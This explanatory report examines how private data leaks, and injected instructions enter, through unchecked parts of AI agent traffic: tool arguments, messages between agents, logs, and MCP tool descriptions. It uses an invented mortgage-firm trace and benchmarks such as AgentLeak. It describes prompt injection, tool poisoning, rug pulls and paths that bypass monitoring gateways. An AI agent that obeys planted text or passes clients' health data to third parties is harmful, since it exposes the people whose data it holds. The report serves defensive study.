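# Information flow through uninspected fields of AI agent traffic

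## What agent traffic contains and which parts are checked

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, calling tools, reading their results and deciding what to do next. A tool is a function outside the model, such as one that opens a file, searches the web or sends a message. Agent traffic is all the content that passes between the model, its tools, other agents and the user while this loop runs. The user usually sees only the request and the final answer. The rest includes the arguments the model sends to tools, the results they return, the tool descriptions given to the model, file names, images, logs and messages to other agents.

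Private data can leave through this less visible traffic, and text from outsiders can enter through it and change what the agent does. Checking only the prompt and the final answer covers nearly everything that passes through a simple chatbot, but it may cover very little of what passes through an agent.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose an employee of a mortgage firm types "summarise this client's file and book a meeting" into an office assistant. The application sends the model this request, a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and a description of every available tool. The model cannot open the file itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model only emits a structured request, and that the application's code, or Anthropic's servers for certain tools, performs the operation and returns the result. The structured request is called a tool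 call and consists of the tool's name and its arguments. The result is called the tool output. The application adds it to the model's context, the text from which the model produces its next words, and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The model then either calls another tool or writes its final answer.

The tools often belong to somebody else. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that defines how language models communicate with external systems, according to Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* For instance, a calendar company might run an MCP server. The application requests the server's list of tools, passes it to the model and forwards the model's calls to the server.

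A trace is the stored record of one agent run, including its messages, tool calls and tool outputs. The invented trace below follows the employee's request through nine records, in a simplified format. The `checked` field, which a real trace would not have, marks the records read by a check of the user's prompt and the final answer.

```json
[
  {"record": 1, "checked": false, "type": "system_prompt",
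   "text": "You are the firm's office assistant. Use the tools provided."},

  {"record": 2, "checked": false, "type": "tool_description",
   "name": "book_meeting",
   "description": "Creates an event and e-mails an invitation to each attendee.",
   "parameters": ["attendees", "time", "notes"]},

  {"record": 3, "checked": true, "type": "user_prompt",
   "text": "Summarise this client's file and book a meeting."},

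  {"record": 4, "checked": false, "type": "tool_call",
   "name": "read_file", "arguments": {"path": "clients/reyes.pdf"}},

  {"record": 5, "checked": false, "type": "tool_output", "answers": 4,
   "content": [
     {"type": "text",
      "text": "Dana Reyes wants to refinance her home loan through an outside broker. In treatment for depression since March. [Here stands a sentence asking AI assistants to copy health details into invitations.]"},
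     {"type": "image", "mimeType": "image/png",
      "data": "(a scanned letter, encoded as base64)"}]},

  {"record": 6, "checked": false, "type": "tool_call",
   "name": "book_meeting",
   "arguments": {"attendees": ["Dana Reyes", "outside broker"],
                 "time": "2026-12-14T10:00",
                 "notes": "Refinancing. Client in treatment for depression since March."}},

  {"record": 7, "checked": false, "type": "tool_output", "answers": 6,
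   "content": [{"type": "text", "text": "Event created. 2 invitations sent."}]},

  {"record": 8, "checked": false, "type": "log_entry",
   "tool": "book_meeting", "status": "ok", "milliseconds": 412},

  {"record": 9, "checked": true, "type": "final_answer",
   "text": "Dana Reyes wants to refinance her home loan. I have booked a meeting for Monday at 10:00."}
]
```

The check reads records 3 and 9 and raises no alarm, since both are harmless. The final answer is accurate and leaves out the client's health, but by then the broker has received her medical history in a calendar invitation. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of research on agent records, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe that even a correct answer does not show whether the tool calls behind it were justified. They also distinguish influence from support, because a tool output can cause a decision without giving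 a good reason for it, as the bracketed sentence in record 5 does here.

OpenAI's *Function calling* states that the platform injects tool definitions into the system message. Anthropic's *Define tools* describes a similar construction and advises developers to write at least three or four sentences about each tool. The calendar company's tool description in Record 2 therefore reaches the model alongside the firm's own instructions, although the employee may never see it.

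### Content flowing in and content flowing out

Prompt injection, a term dating from 2022, is text in outside data that the model treats as an instruction. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV for the recruiter's model to approve it. SQL injection, an older attack on databases, can be prevented with a parameterised query, which marks one part as data so that the database engine can never execute that part as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable, and he recommends limiting what a misled model can do.

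OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) analyses these attacks in terms of a source, a way to influence the system, and a sink, a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. In the trace, the source is the client's file in record 5 and the sink is the `notes` argument in record 6. Guarding the source alone has not worked well. In 2025, outside researchers reported an e-mail attack on ChatGPT that succeeded in half of the tests with one particular user request. OpenAI writes that filters which classify incoming text do not usually catch fully developed attacks, because the task comes close to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. The company therefore also checks outgoing data with a mechanism called Safe Url, which looks for information from the conversation that is about to reach a third party and either asks the user to confirm or blocks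 the transmission.

Private data can also leave without an attacker or injected text. Even without the bracketed sentence in record 5, the model might have put the client's illness in the invitation so that the broker would come prepared, and the disclosure would be the same. AgentLeak, the subject of the next section, measured how much private data leaves through tool arguments, messages between agents and logs. Injected text can also do harm without any private data leaving, for example by making the summary false.

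### Three ways a channel goes uninspected

A channel is any field or medium through which content reaches or leaves a model. A channel is uninspected if nobody records its content, if no check reads the recorded content, or if a check reads the content but cannot interpret it. Fixing one of these faults may not help with another.

Record 7 of the trace confirms that the calendar service sent two invitations, but the trace does not include the invitations themselves. The service composed and mailed them on its own machines, and if it had attached further details, a reader of the trace would not know. Similarly, the log entry in record 8 gives the tool's name, status and duration but omits the arguments. A firm that stored only such entries could later establish that a booking took place but not what the booking disclosed. Better checks would not help, because the missing content was never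 recorded.

The trace includes the `notes` argument in record 6, but the firm's check never opens that record. A simple search for health terms would find the sentence about the client's treatment, which is in plain English. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the MCP specification that covers tool calls, recommends that client programs log tool use and show tool inputs to the user before sending them, to avoid malicious or accidental leaks. An application can follow the protocol without doing either.

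The scanned letter in record 5 is encoded in Base64, which writes binary data as ordinary letters, digits and a few symbols. A text filter could scan every character of the encoded image without finding any of the letter's words, while a model that accepts images may read the letter easily. Tool outputs under Model Context Protocol can contain audio, links, embedded files and structured data as well as images and text. A check has to interpret every type of content the model can interpret, or it will pass content that it has scanned but not interpreted.

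### The confinement problem

The worry that a program will pass on data entrusted to it is much older than language models. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs somebody else's program, the service, on confidential data. Access controls can keep the service away from everything else the customer owns, but they cannot stop it from sending the confidential data to the service's owner. Constraining the service to prevent this is the confinement problem. Lampson pointed out that a service that computes wrongly leaves evidence in its outputs, whereas a leak generally leaves no sign.

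Lampson's list of possible leaks starts with obvious ones, such as a file in the owner's directory or a message to the owner's program. It also includes information hidden in the bill for the service and deliberate changes in the computer's load that another program can observe. He sorted the routes into storage, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, "those not intended for information transfer at all". Making a system trustworthy would require listing every channel and blocking each one, and he doubted that any rigorous method could find them all in a system of even moderate complexity.

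The `notes` field is a legitimate channel in this sense, and Lampson's remedies are awkward to apply to it. Total isolation, which bars the confined program from calling any other program, would close the channel, but the agent could not then book a meeting. A weaker rule, transitivity, lets the program call others that are trusted or also confined, so the calendar service would have to be one or the other. Masking requires the caller to determine everything the program puts into its legitimate and covert channels. The employee would then have to dictate the attendees, the time and the wording, and would have little use for the agent.

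It is easier to accept some leakage and limit its size. Lampson estimated that a suitably restricted form of bill could carry only a few bits or tens of bits. Similarly, if a booking tool has fixed attendees, no notes field and a choice of 80 half-hour slots in a working week, the choice of slot can convey at most log₂ 80, or about 6.3 bits, per booking, which is far too little for a medical history.

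In Lampson's 1973 account, a service leaks data for its owner's benefit, so a customer who trusts the owner has less to fear. An AI agent can leak data for the benefit of whoever wrote a document that the model reads during a run, so trusting the software company is not enough.

### Complete mediation

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles for protection mechanisms. One of them, complete mediation, is that "every access to every object must be checked for authority." The rule covers start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. Under it, designers should be suspicious of any shortcut that reuses the result of an earlier check, because permissions may have changed since. The rule also implies that the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request.

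That last requirement is the hardest to meet with a language model. The booking call in record 6 reaches the calendar under the employee's authority, whether the employee's words or the file's prompted it. A guard at the calendar that checks only the caller's identity will let it through. Saltzer and Schroeder also described a more ambitious kind of control, "putting strings on information", which continues to restrict data after its release. Their example, a system of the time called ADEPT, labelled each output file with the highest classification among its inputs. FIDES, described in a later section, uses data labels in a related way to decide which tool calls an agent may make.

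*LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025) applies complete mediation to agents in a design called AgentSandbox. A new agent starts with no personal information about the user. It has to request each item from a gatekeeper, which checks every request against the current policy. A separate firewall examines every message between the agent and the outside world.

### Guardrails, monitors and coverage

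A guardrail is an automatic check that can block or change content while the agent runs. A monitor is a program, usually another model, that reviews traces and flags suspicious ones. A guardrail on record 6 could have stopped the invitation, while a monitor reading the finished trace could only have alerted the firm after it was sent. Anthropic runs web searches and some other tools on its own servers, and these usually finish before the application receives any record of them, which is too late for a guardrail in the application to intervene.

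Saltzer and Schroeder called the monitor's approach compromise recording, and compared it to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet. A thief can get in, but the owner will notice the damage. They thought it less useful in computers, where a clever intruder can undo the damage and erase the record. Their objection still applies. Wang and colleagues found little reporting of traces that reveal tampering in the 71 works they reviewed, although they selected the works by following citations and may have missed some.

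Coverage is the share of traffic, and of the fields within it, that a check reads. In the invented trace, the check reads two of nine records, or 22 percent. A different check might open all nine records but look only at the tool names in records 4 and 6. It would cover 100 percent of records and still miss the leak. A coverage figure is therefore of little use unless the reader knows whether it counts records or fields.

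Developers can also misjudge their own coverage. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes a gateway, a program that tool calls must pass through, which runs inside the kernel, the core of an operating system. The first version claimed that all 123 paths were mediated. A later test enumerated 59 paths from agent to system, of which 43 (about 73 percent) were mediated, and the author withdrew the claim. The MCP tools themselves were mediated, but the admitted gaps included six paths by which programs make requests directly to the operating system.

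Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U (2026), in *guardscope*, studied the problem more systematically. They listed 15 paths by which an agent can act and eight arrangements of controls, including one with no control at all. They then ran a fixed workload and compared each control's record with what the kernel observed, classing every action as checked, bypassed or prevented. The simplest gateway reliably checks only one of the 15 paths, tool calls sent over HTTP. Controls inside the agent's software check more, but they miss, for example, a background process that keeps running after the tool call that launched it has returned. Five paths go unchecked in every arrangement except control from the kernel. The workload exercised only four of the 15 paths, so much of this comes from analysis of the designs rather than measurement.

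Kernel-level control has the opposite weakness. It can observe nearly everything the agent's processes do, but its records contain no payload content. For the booking in record 6, it could record that the assistant opened a connection to the calendar service, but not the sentence about the client's health. The gateway could read that sentence if the call went through it. Toyoda and colleagues treat this as a trade-off between how many actions a control can check and how much of each action it can inspect.

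## AgentLeak: private data in tool arguments, agent messages and logs

AgentLeak is a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) that measures how much private data AI agents pass on through channels users do not see. El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) introduced it after auditing healthcare systems in which several agents divide the work. They found that a scheduling agent gave the user a clean appointment confirmation but sent the patient's complete medical record to a second agent.

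In AgentLeak's tests, messages between agents leaked private data in 68.8 percent of runs, and final outputs did so in 27.2 percent. The models date from 2024 and some of the figures are weaker evidence than they appear, but experiments on 2026 models also find that agents often give tools private data that the task does not require.

### Scenarios and channels

The benchmark has 1,000 scenarios, 250 each from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. Each scenario contains a task, a set of tools and a "vault" of private fields such as diagnoses, salaries and account numbers. The median vault has 29 fields, and the task needs only 3 of them. Two domain experts rated every field, and a field was allowed only if both thought the task at least probably required it. Any other vault field that appears in a channel is a leak. For instance, a scheduling agent may pass on a patient's name and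 preferred times but not the diagnosis.

El Yagoubi and colleagues recorded only whether each channel leaked, so a run that reveals one unnecessary phone number counts the same as one that reveals a whole medical history.

Half of the scenarios involve no attacker. In a quarter, an attacker plants content in web pages or documents that the agents read, and in the last quarter the attacker controls a tool or one of the agents. Each scenario ran on five models (Mistral Large, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B), once with a single agent and once with a coordinator that delegates work to a second agent. After 21 traces were excluded for timeouts or incomplete records, 4,979 remained, each containing both the single-agent and two-agent runs.

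AgentLeak can record seven channels, but the evidence for them is very uneven:

| Channel | Runs with a leak | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Final output | 27.2% | 4,979 traces |
| Messages between agents | 68.8% | 4,979 traces |
| Shared memory, which agents read and write | 46.7% | 4,979 traces |
| Tool arguments | 62% to 86%, depending on the model | 100 scenarios per model |
| Logs | higher than tool arguments; 85% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 scenarios per model |
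| Tool outputs | no rate | one demonstration run per model |
| Files and stored records | no rate | demonstration only |

### How the benchmark detects a leak

A private fact can appear word for word or in paraphrase, so AgentLeak searches for leaks in three tiers. The first looks for canaries, unique marker strings planted among the private data. The second looks for known formats, such as US social security numbers, valid card numbers and diagnosis codes. In the third, a language model judges whether a text conveys a private fact in other words, for example by mentioning diabetes treatment in place of the diagnosis code.

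On 1,000 labelled pieces of trace, the first tier found 8 percent of the leaks, the first two found 18 percent and all three found 93.4 percent. El Yagoubi and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 4.8 percent and a false-negative rate of 7.4 percent for the judge, but give its false-positive rate as 6.2 percent in their comparison of methods. A domain expert confirmed 94 of 100 leaks that the system reported.

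AgentLeak describes its leakage rates as lower bounds because the judge misses some paraphrases, but false alarms raise the measured rates. If the detector flags 92.6 percent of leaking channels and 4.8 percent of clean ones, an observed rate *r* corresponds to a true rate of (*r* − 0.048) / (0.926 − 0.048). The rate for messages would then rise from 68.8 to about 73 percent and the rate for final outputs would fall from 27.2 to about 25.5 percent, slightly widening the gap between them.

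The breakdown by tier is much less well supported. El Yagoubi and colleagues write that 82 percent of leaks were paraphrases that only the judge could detect, and conclude that pattern matching misses most violations. That percentage is based on 226 leaks (18 canaries, 24 structured fields and 184 paraphrases), but their main results imply that more than 3,400 traces leaked.

A later experiment, *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (Ogundoyin and Ikram, 2026), points to the opposite conclusion. It reused 485 of the scenarios and all seven channels, and exact and structured matching identified leaks in 57.5 percent of its 122,220 checks. Human annotators labelled a sample of 299 cases left for the judge and found only 32 leaks. Part of the difference arises because the first tier in this experiment searched for verbatim copies of the private value as well as for canaries. The share of leaks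 that need a judge therefore depends heavily on how thorough the matching is.

### Results by channel

Dividing the work between two agents reduced leaks in the final output from 43.2 percent of single-agent runs to 27.2 percent of two-agent runs. But the second agent also added two channels, messages between agents and shared memory, and 68.9 percent of two-agent runs leaked through at least one of the three channels. Shared memory did not raise this total, because every run with a memory leak also leaked through a message or the final output.

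Attacks explain little of the leakage. In the main test, messages leaked in 69.3 percent of traces without an attacker, 70.6 percent with a weak one and 66.3 percent with a strong one. In a smaller, attack-free test of four frameworks (software libraries for building agents and connecting them), messages leaked in only 28 to 35 percent of runs, compared with 68.8 percent in the main test. Something else about the scenarios or the set-up must account for this gap of more than 30 points, since the attack-free part of the main test leaked just as much as the rest. El Yagoubi and colleagues instead attribute the gap to the attacks.

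AgentLeak also calls the problem systemic, because four very different frameworks had similar rates. But the choice of framework can evidently matter a great deal. Ogundoyin and Ikram tested eight frameworks with the same model and scenarios, and measured leakage of 0.29 percent with Google ADK and 43.38 percent with AutoGen. They measured 25.5 percent with LangChain and 21.0 percent with CrewAI, both of which AgentLeak had also tested, and less than 0.7 percent with each of four frameworks that AgentLeak had not included. Agents sometimes garbled the private values, which can lower the measured rate, but the frameworks still divided into a high-leakage and a low-leakage group when Ogundoyin and Ikram counted only values reproduced exactly.

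Tool arguments leaked private data in 62 percent of scenarios with GPT-4o-mini and 86 percent with Llama 3.3 70B. With 100 scenarios per model, each figure has a margin of error of roughly 7 to 10 percentage points, which is too wide to rank models with similar rates. Unlike in the main test, almost none of the final outputs in this sample leaked. Logs leaked more often than tool arguments. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked through tool arguments in 74 percent of scenarios and through logs in 85 percent, because the logs included its reasoning about private details that it then kept out of the tool call.

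### The 41.7 percent figure

Of the 4,979 traces, 68.9 percent leaked somewhere. In 2,076, the final output was clean but a message or the shared memory leaked, so an audit of final outputs alone would have missed 60.5 percent of the traces that leaked. El Yagoubi and colleagues understate this when they write that such an audit would miss 41.7 percent of violations, because 41.7 percent is a share of all traces, including those with no leak.

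The same correction for each model gives a less obvious result:

| Model | Final output leaked | Messages leaked | Only internal channels leaked | Missed share of leaking traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3% | 28.1% | 24.8% | 88.3% |
| GPT-4o | 17.2% | 76.8% | 59.6% | 77.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.9% | 67.8% | 41.3% | 60.6% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 96.2% | 48.7% | 50.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 41.2% | 75.3% | 34.2% | 45.4% |
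| All | 27.2% | 68.8% | 41.7% | 60.5% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked least on both channels, but an output audit would have missed a larger share of its leaking traces than of any other model's. Such an audit can detect little when a model rarely leaks in its final output. Even the corrected figures overstate how much the audit would catch, because they count a trace as caught if its final output contained any leak, including when the messages revealed far more.

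### Whether sharing inside one system is a leak

Suppose the mortgage firm's assistant consists of a coordinator and a scheduling agent, and the coordinator forwards Dana Reyes's whole file when the scheduler needs only her name and a time. AgentLeak would count this as a leak. But if both agents ran on the same servers under the same access rules, and nobody else could read their messages, the client might reasonably argue that nobody had learned anything new about her.

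El Yagoubi and colleagues anticipate the objection and distinguish a breach of policy, in which an agent shares more data than the task needs, from a breach of confidentiality, in which the data reaches an unauthorised party. They place between the two the added risk that a compromised agent, careless logging or an overlong retention period will later expose the data. Their benchmark measures breaches of policy. They defend this strict standard by citing data-protection laws, such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, that require organisations to minimise even their internal use of data, but they let each organisation decide how far to trust its own agents.

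Ogundoyin and Ikram define a violation as a value reaching an agent that doesn't have permission to see it, so the same value may be allowed for one agent and not for another. They ran the same scenarios with two agents and then with larger groups, whose extra members had no permission to see the private data. The share of scenarios with at least one unauthorised disclosure stayed between 60.6 and 62.8 percent across these arrangements. But the share in which private data reached an added agent rose from zero with two agents, where none had been added, to 49.9 percent in an attack-free hierarchy of seven.

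A call to an outside service sends data outside the firm, so a leak there cannot be defended by saying that everyone involved is a trusted insider. This makes the tool-argument leak rates the most serious in AgentLeak if they are accurate, but they come from 100 scenarios per model, and a second experiment seems to contradict them.

### CIPL: internal exposure and external leakage

*Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents Channel Inversion for Privacy Leakage (CIPL), a framework for comparing leaks across different kinds of agent. CIPL describes an agent as a five-part pipeline that starts with a private source, such as a firm's client files. Selection picks the items relevant to a request, assembly puts them into the model's context, and execution produces a result. The last part, observation, is whatever an outsider can see, which may be an answer,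 a tool argument or an echoed tool output.

CIPL distinguishes internal exposure, the set *U* of private items that the system selected and used, from external leakage, the set *V* of items that an attacker can recover from the visible channel. A trial leaks if *V* contains any item, and leaks completely if *V* contains every item in *U*. If an agent uses a client's file to answer a question without revealing it, *U* contains the file and *V* is empty. A message between two agents is therefore external leakage only if an attacker can read it, so much of what AgentLeak counts as leakage between agents would be internal exposure in CIPL.

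Huang and colleagues tested five models with 30 queries each, repeated with five random seeds. In their main experiment, the queries asked the agent to disclose private content. Agents that retrieved records from a memory disclosed every selected item in every trial. Agents that retrieved documents leaked something in 80 to 98 percent of trials but everything in at most 21 percent. For tools, Huang and colleagues also ran a control that kept the task and removed the requests for disclosure:

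| Channel | Trials with a leak when the prompt asked for disclosure | Trials with a leak when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Tool arguments | 26.7% to 100% | 0% to 2.7% |
| Echoed tool outputs | 36.7% to 100% | 0% to 6.7% |

Each range runs from the lowest to the highest of the five models. GPT-4o leaked through tool arguments in 99.3 percent of trials in the main experiment and in none of the control trials. Huang and colleagues conclude that the attack, rather than ordinary work, caused the strong leakage.

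In AgentLeak, the lowest leak rate for tool arguments was 62 percent. AgentLeak and CIPL both tested GPT-4o, so the choice of model cannot explain the whole difference between their results. Their different definitions of a leak explain some of it. AgentLeak counts any field outside a very short allowed list, even if paraphrased, while CIPL's main measure counts recognisable items recovered from the source. But in a separate check of 200 CIPL outputs, human readers found paraphrased leaks in only 12 that exact matching had marked as clean, so paraphrase is unlikely to account for a gap of 60 points.

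The difference in tasks probably matters more. CIPL's tool experiment used a source of only five items and a workflow built to isolate one channel. Without the request for disclosure, the agent may have had little reason to put private content in the tool argument. AgentLeak's agents handle patient records and client accounts, and their tools need some of that data. So an agent must choose 3 of 29 fields and can easily include a fourth.

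A demonstration in AgentLeak supports CIPL's emphasis on the prompt. El Yagoubi and colleagues built a portfolio-management application with deliberate flaws, including an instruction to check a client's bank account number with a calculator tool. Four of the five models leaked private data through tool arguments in that application. The two experiments conflict only if either rate is meant to apply to tool use in general. CIPL shows that an agent can work with private data in its context and keep it out of tool arguments, but not that agents will do so when the tool's arguments can hold the data and the task gives them a plausible reason to include it.

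### Tests on models of 2026

Much newer models fail in the same situation. Fu and Fu (2026), in *ArguShield*, tested four of them (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.1, Kimi-K2.7-Code and Qwen3.7-Plus) on 120 tasks in travel, shopping and healthcare, with no attacker and no request to disclose anything unnecessary. The agents completed 96 percent of the tasks but released about 80 percent of the private values they should have withheld or asked the user about. In a hotel booking, for example, an agent might add the passport number and home address from the user's profile because the form had a field that could hold them. Fu and Fu cite a survey of 2,344 tool specifications for OpenAI's GPTs, in which 36.9 percent had at least one loosely defined text field such as `notes` or `context`.

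Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result in *ToolPrivacyBench*, which tested nine agents on 2,150 cases without attacks. For each case, they listed which facts each tool may receive. A clinic's registration and prescription tools may receive a symptom, for instance, but its payment tool may not. They compared this list with the arguments the tools actually received. On the cases written specifically to test privacy, the agents scored between 92 and 98 out of 100 for completing the work. Yet they put a forbidden fact into a support ticket in 51 percent of the opportunities to do so, and into a handoff note to another team in 35 percent.

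These results resolve most of the apparent conflict in AgentLeak's favour, showing that agents do put private data into tool arguments during ordinary work. But its range of 62 to 86 percent can't be used to predict the rate for any particular system, because rates vary greatly with the model and the task.

Leak rates varied widely between agents in two benchmarks that measure what reaches the final recipient, such as a colleague who gets an e-mail. In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) tested 15 agents on everyday office and household requests. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 13.7 percent of scenarios and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 98.3 percent, although both usually included the information the user wanted to send. In *AgentCIScope*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 12 agents on 936 tasks and found rates from 32.5 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 94.4 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Repeating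 each task five times raised the rates by 4 to 19 percentage points, so a single run understates the risk of regular use. Average leakage was 17.1 percent for credit-card details and 84.7 percent for personal preferences.

Both benchmarks use tasks selected or rewritten to make oversharing likely, so Goel and Gurevych advise readers to use their rates to compare agents, not to predict leakage in deployment.

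Ogundoyin and Ikram ran the closest repeat of AgentLeak on newer models, keeping its scenarios and seven channels. When they added agents without permission to see the private data, GPT-5-mini passed it to at least one of them in 57 to 66 percent of scenarios and Gemini-3.7-Flash in 9 to 12 percent. Both are small, inexpensive models, so the results are weak evidence of how the strongest models of late 2026 share data with one another. Guo and colleagues give one example of a leak by one of those stronger models. In their benchmark, an agent built on GPT-6 Astra included a sensitive background-check record in an update it was asked to send a hiring manager about a candidate.

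### Filters and interceptors

El Yagoubi and colleagues also tested defences on a selected set of attack-free scenarios. A filter on the final output cut leaks in that output from 48 to 1 percent of runs, but leakage through messages and memory stayed at 31 percent because the filter does not inspect those channels. A prompt instruction to protect privacy cut final-output leaks from 48 to 19 percent, and leakage through messages and memory only from 31 to 29 percent.

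They then built an interceptor that applies the same kind of redaction to messages and memory writes before they arrive. In 120 scenarios on CrewAI and LangChain, internal leakage fell from 31.5 to 2.4 percent, while task success fell from 78.6 to 73.9 percent. In most of the lost tasks, the agents had a legitimate need to share data. Under stricter settings that blocked all sharing of sensitive data, task success was 35 to 65 percent.

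The 2.4 percent is close to a best case because the interceptor masked fields using each scenario's list of private and permitted data. A deployed filter would have no such list for the contents of an arbitrary file. Ogundoyin and Ikram tested filters that had to detect private values themselves. Redacting everything the detector found left 28.3 percent of unauthorised disclosures in place and kept only 20.5 percent of permitted ones. Their system, RECONS, checks whether the recipient is allowed to have a value before changing it. It left a similar 29.25 percent of unauthorised disclosures but kept 94.1 percent of permitted ones, although only 10 of the 405 test scenarios contained any permitted disclosures.

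Of the leaks that remained under RECONS, 95.5 percent were values that the detector had missed. Before tuning, it found 85.3 percent of the formatted identifiers, such as account numbers, in messages between agents, but only 39.2 percent of those in tool arguments. A tool argument may contain a number without the words that usually explain it in a message, so a filter that works well on conversation may do poorly on tool calls.

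Fu and Fu propose ArguShield, a system for tool calls that examines each value before the call runs. It checks where the value came from, whether the task needs it and whether this tool should receive it, and then sends the value, removes it or asks the user. In the mortgage firm's calendar invitation, it might send the meeting time, ask about a phone number copied from the client's profile and remove the sentence about her treatment for depression.

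On Fu and Fu's tasks, ArguShield cut unauthorised release from 84 to 9 percent in everyday cases and from 76 to 6 percent in cases with stricter limits. Task success was 97 percent when a simulated user approved every request and about 93 percent when the user refused them all. A privacy instruction alone kept unauthorised release at 8 percent or less, but task success fell to between 48 and 87 percent because the agents also withheld data that the tools needed. ArguShield requested approval for roughly a fifth of all values, and Fu and Fu did not test whether real users would read so many requests before approving them. ArguShield does not check messages between agents, shared memory or final outputs.

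## The Model Context Protocol: tool descriptions and metadata that users do not see

Whether a tool should receive a client's phone number or diagnosis depends on what the tool does. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the model relies on text written by the tool's provider to determine this. The text enters the model's context before any tool runs, and users may never see it. The provider can also change it after a user has approved the tool.

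Malicious text in these fields can redirect an agent. In a July 2026 test of 18 models, attacks through MCP succeeded in 22.9 percent of runs, with rates for individual models ranging from 0.4 to 49.7 percent. A scan of public servers found no obvious examples of such text, but it could examine tool descriptions from only some of the servers.

### What an MCP server sends

When the mortgage firm's assistant connects to the calendar company's server, it requests a list of tools. The server's entry for the booking tool might look like this invented example:

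```json
{
  "name": "book_meeting",
  "title": "Book a meeting",
  "description": "Creates an event and e-mails an invitation to each attendee.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "attendees": {"type": "array", "description": "People to invite"},
      "time": {"type": "string", "description": "Start time"},
      "notes": {"type": "string", "description": "Anything the attendees should know"}
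    },
    "required": ["attendees", "time"]
  },
  "outputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {"event_id": {"type": "string"}}
  },
  "annotations": {"readOnlyHint": false, "destructiveHint": false, "openWorldHint": true},
  "_meta": {"com.example/region": "eu"}
}
```

The input schema defines the tool's arguments, each of which can have its own description. The description of `notes` is harmless here, but a differently worded one could easily prompt a model to mention the client's illness.

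The table follows the July 2026 specification. The protocol does not prescribe a user interface, so the middle columns give the usual or intended treatment, and clients (the applications that connect to servers) may differ.

| Field | Reaches the model | Shown to the user | Specification on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| `name` | Yes | Often, if there is no title | Unique only within one server |
| `title`, `icons` | Not needed | Yes, as labels | Some icon files can contain executable code |
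| `description` | Yes | If the client chooses | A "hint" to the model |
| `inputSchema` | Yes, with its descriptions | Usually only the arguments of a call, if anything | Servers must validate inputs |
| `outputSchema` | Sometimes | Rarely | Clients should check results against it |
| `annotations` | Not intended | Indirectly, through approval prompts | Untrusted unless the server is trusted |
| `_meta` | Not intended | Rarely | The server's stated name and version are unverified |
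| Results: `content`, `structuredContent` | Yes, in one or both forms | If the client chooses | Clients should validate results first |

Annotations are hints about a tool's behaviour, such as whether it only reads data or can also delete it. According to Vaughan's *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (2026), OpenAI's coding agent, Codex CLI, may run a tool marked read-only without asking but requires approval for one marked destructive. A dishonest server could mark a tool that deletes files as read-only. The Model Context Protocol's schema reference therefore warns clients never to base decisions about tool use on annotations from untrusted servers. Its entry for descriptions has no such warning, although models choose tools largely by their descriptions.

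Tool results also have less obvious fields. Since July, Model Context Protocol (2026) has allowed `structuredContent` to hold any JSON value, including nested objects and lists. The server should supply the same data as text for older clients, but a check that reads only the text can miss data if the server doesn't make the two copies match. Error messages can also reach the model, because clients should pass on a tool's errors so that the model can correct its call.

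Metadata can also carry private data out. A server can mark an argument to be copied into an HTTP header, where proxies and other network intermediaries can read it without opening the message body. If the calendar company marked `notes` this way, the sentence about Dana Reyes's depression would also appear in the header. The Model Context Protocol includes advice to server developers not to mark sensitive arguments, but the developer of a calendar tool cannot know what a model will write in a free-text field.

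### Influence without a tool call

Because the model receives every available tool's description, a tool can influence a run even if the model never calls it. Suppose the mortgage firm has also connected a currency converter. The converter's description is in the context while the model writes the calendar invitation, so an instruction hidden in the description could change what the invitation contains. The trace would show a call to the calendar and none to the converter, so an investigator with only a log of tool calls would have no reason to suspect the converter. Blocking calls to the converter would not have prevented the leak.

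*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) cites MCP-ITP, an automated tool-poisoning attack that succeeded in 84.2 percent of tests without the agent calling the malicious tool.

Text that users do not see can also appear outside tool descriptions. The Go programming language's code for an earlier version of the protocol includes a server-wide `instructions` field, which clients can use to improve the model's understanding of the tools. A filter that read only tool descriptions would miss this field.

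### Warnings and changes since 2025

In April 2025, the security company Invariant Labs showed that hidden instructions in tool descriptions could make the popular applications Claude Desktop and Cursor leak data. The attack became known as tool poisoning. Researchers later built MCPTox, a benchmark based on 45 real MCP servers, and reported attack success rates of up to 72.8 percent.

A server can change a tool description after it has been approved. Security researchers call this a rug pull when the server gains trust and then turns malicious. Under the specification, servers should announce changes to their tool list, but only to clients that have subscribed to these notices, and a malicious server can send none. Servers must also keep the list the same across connections, but a client that sees only its own connection cannot verify that they do.

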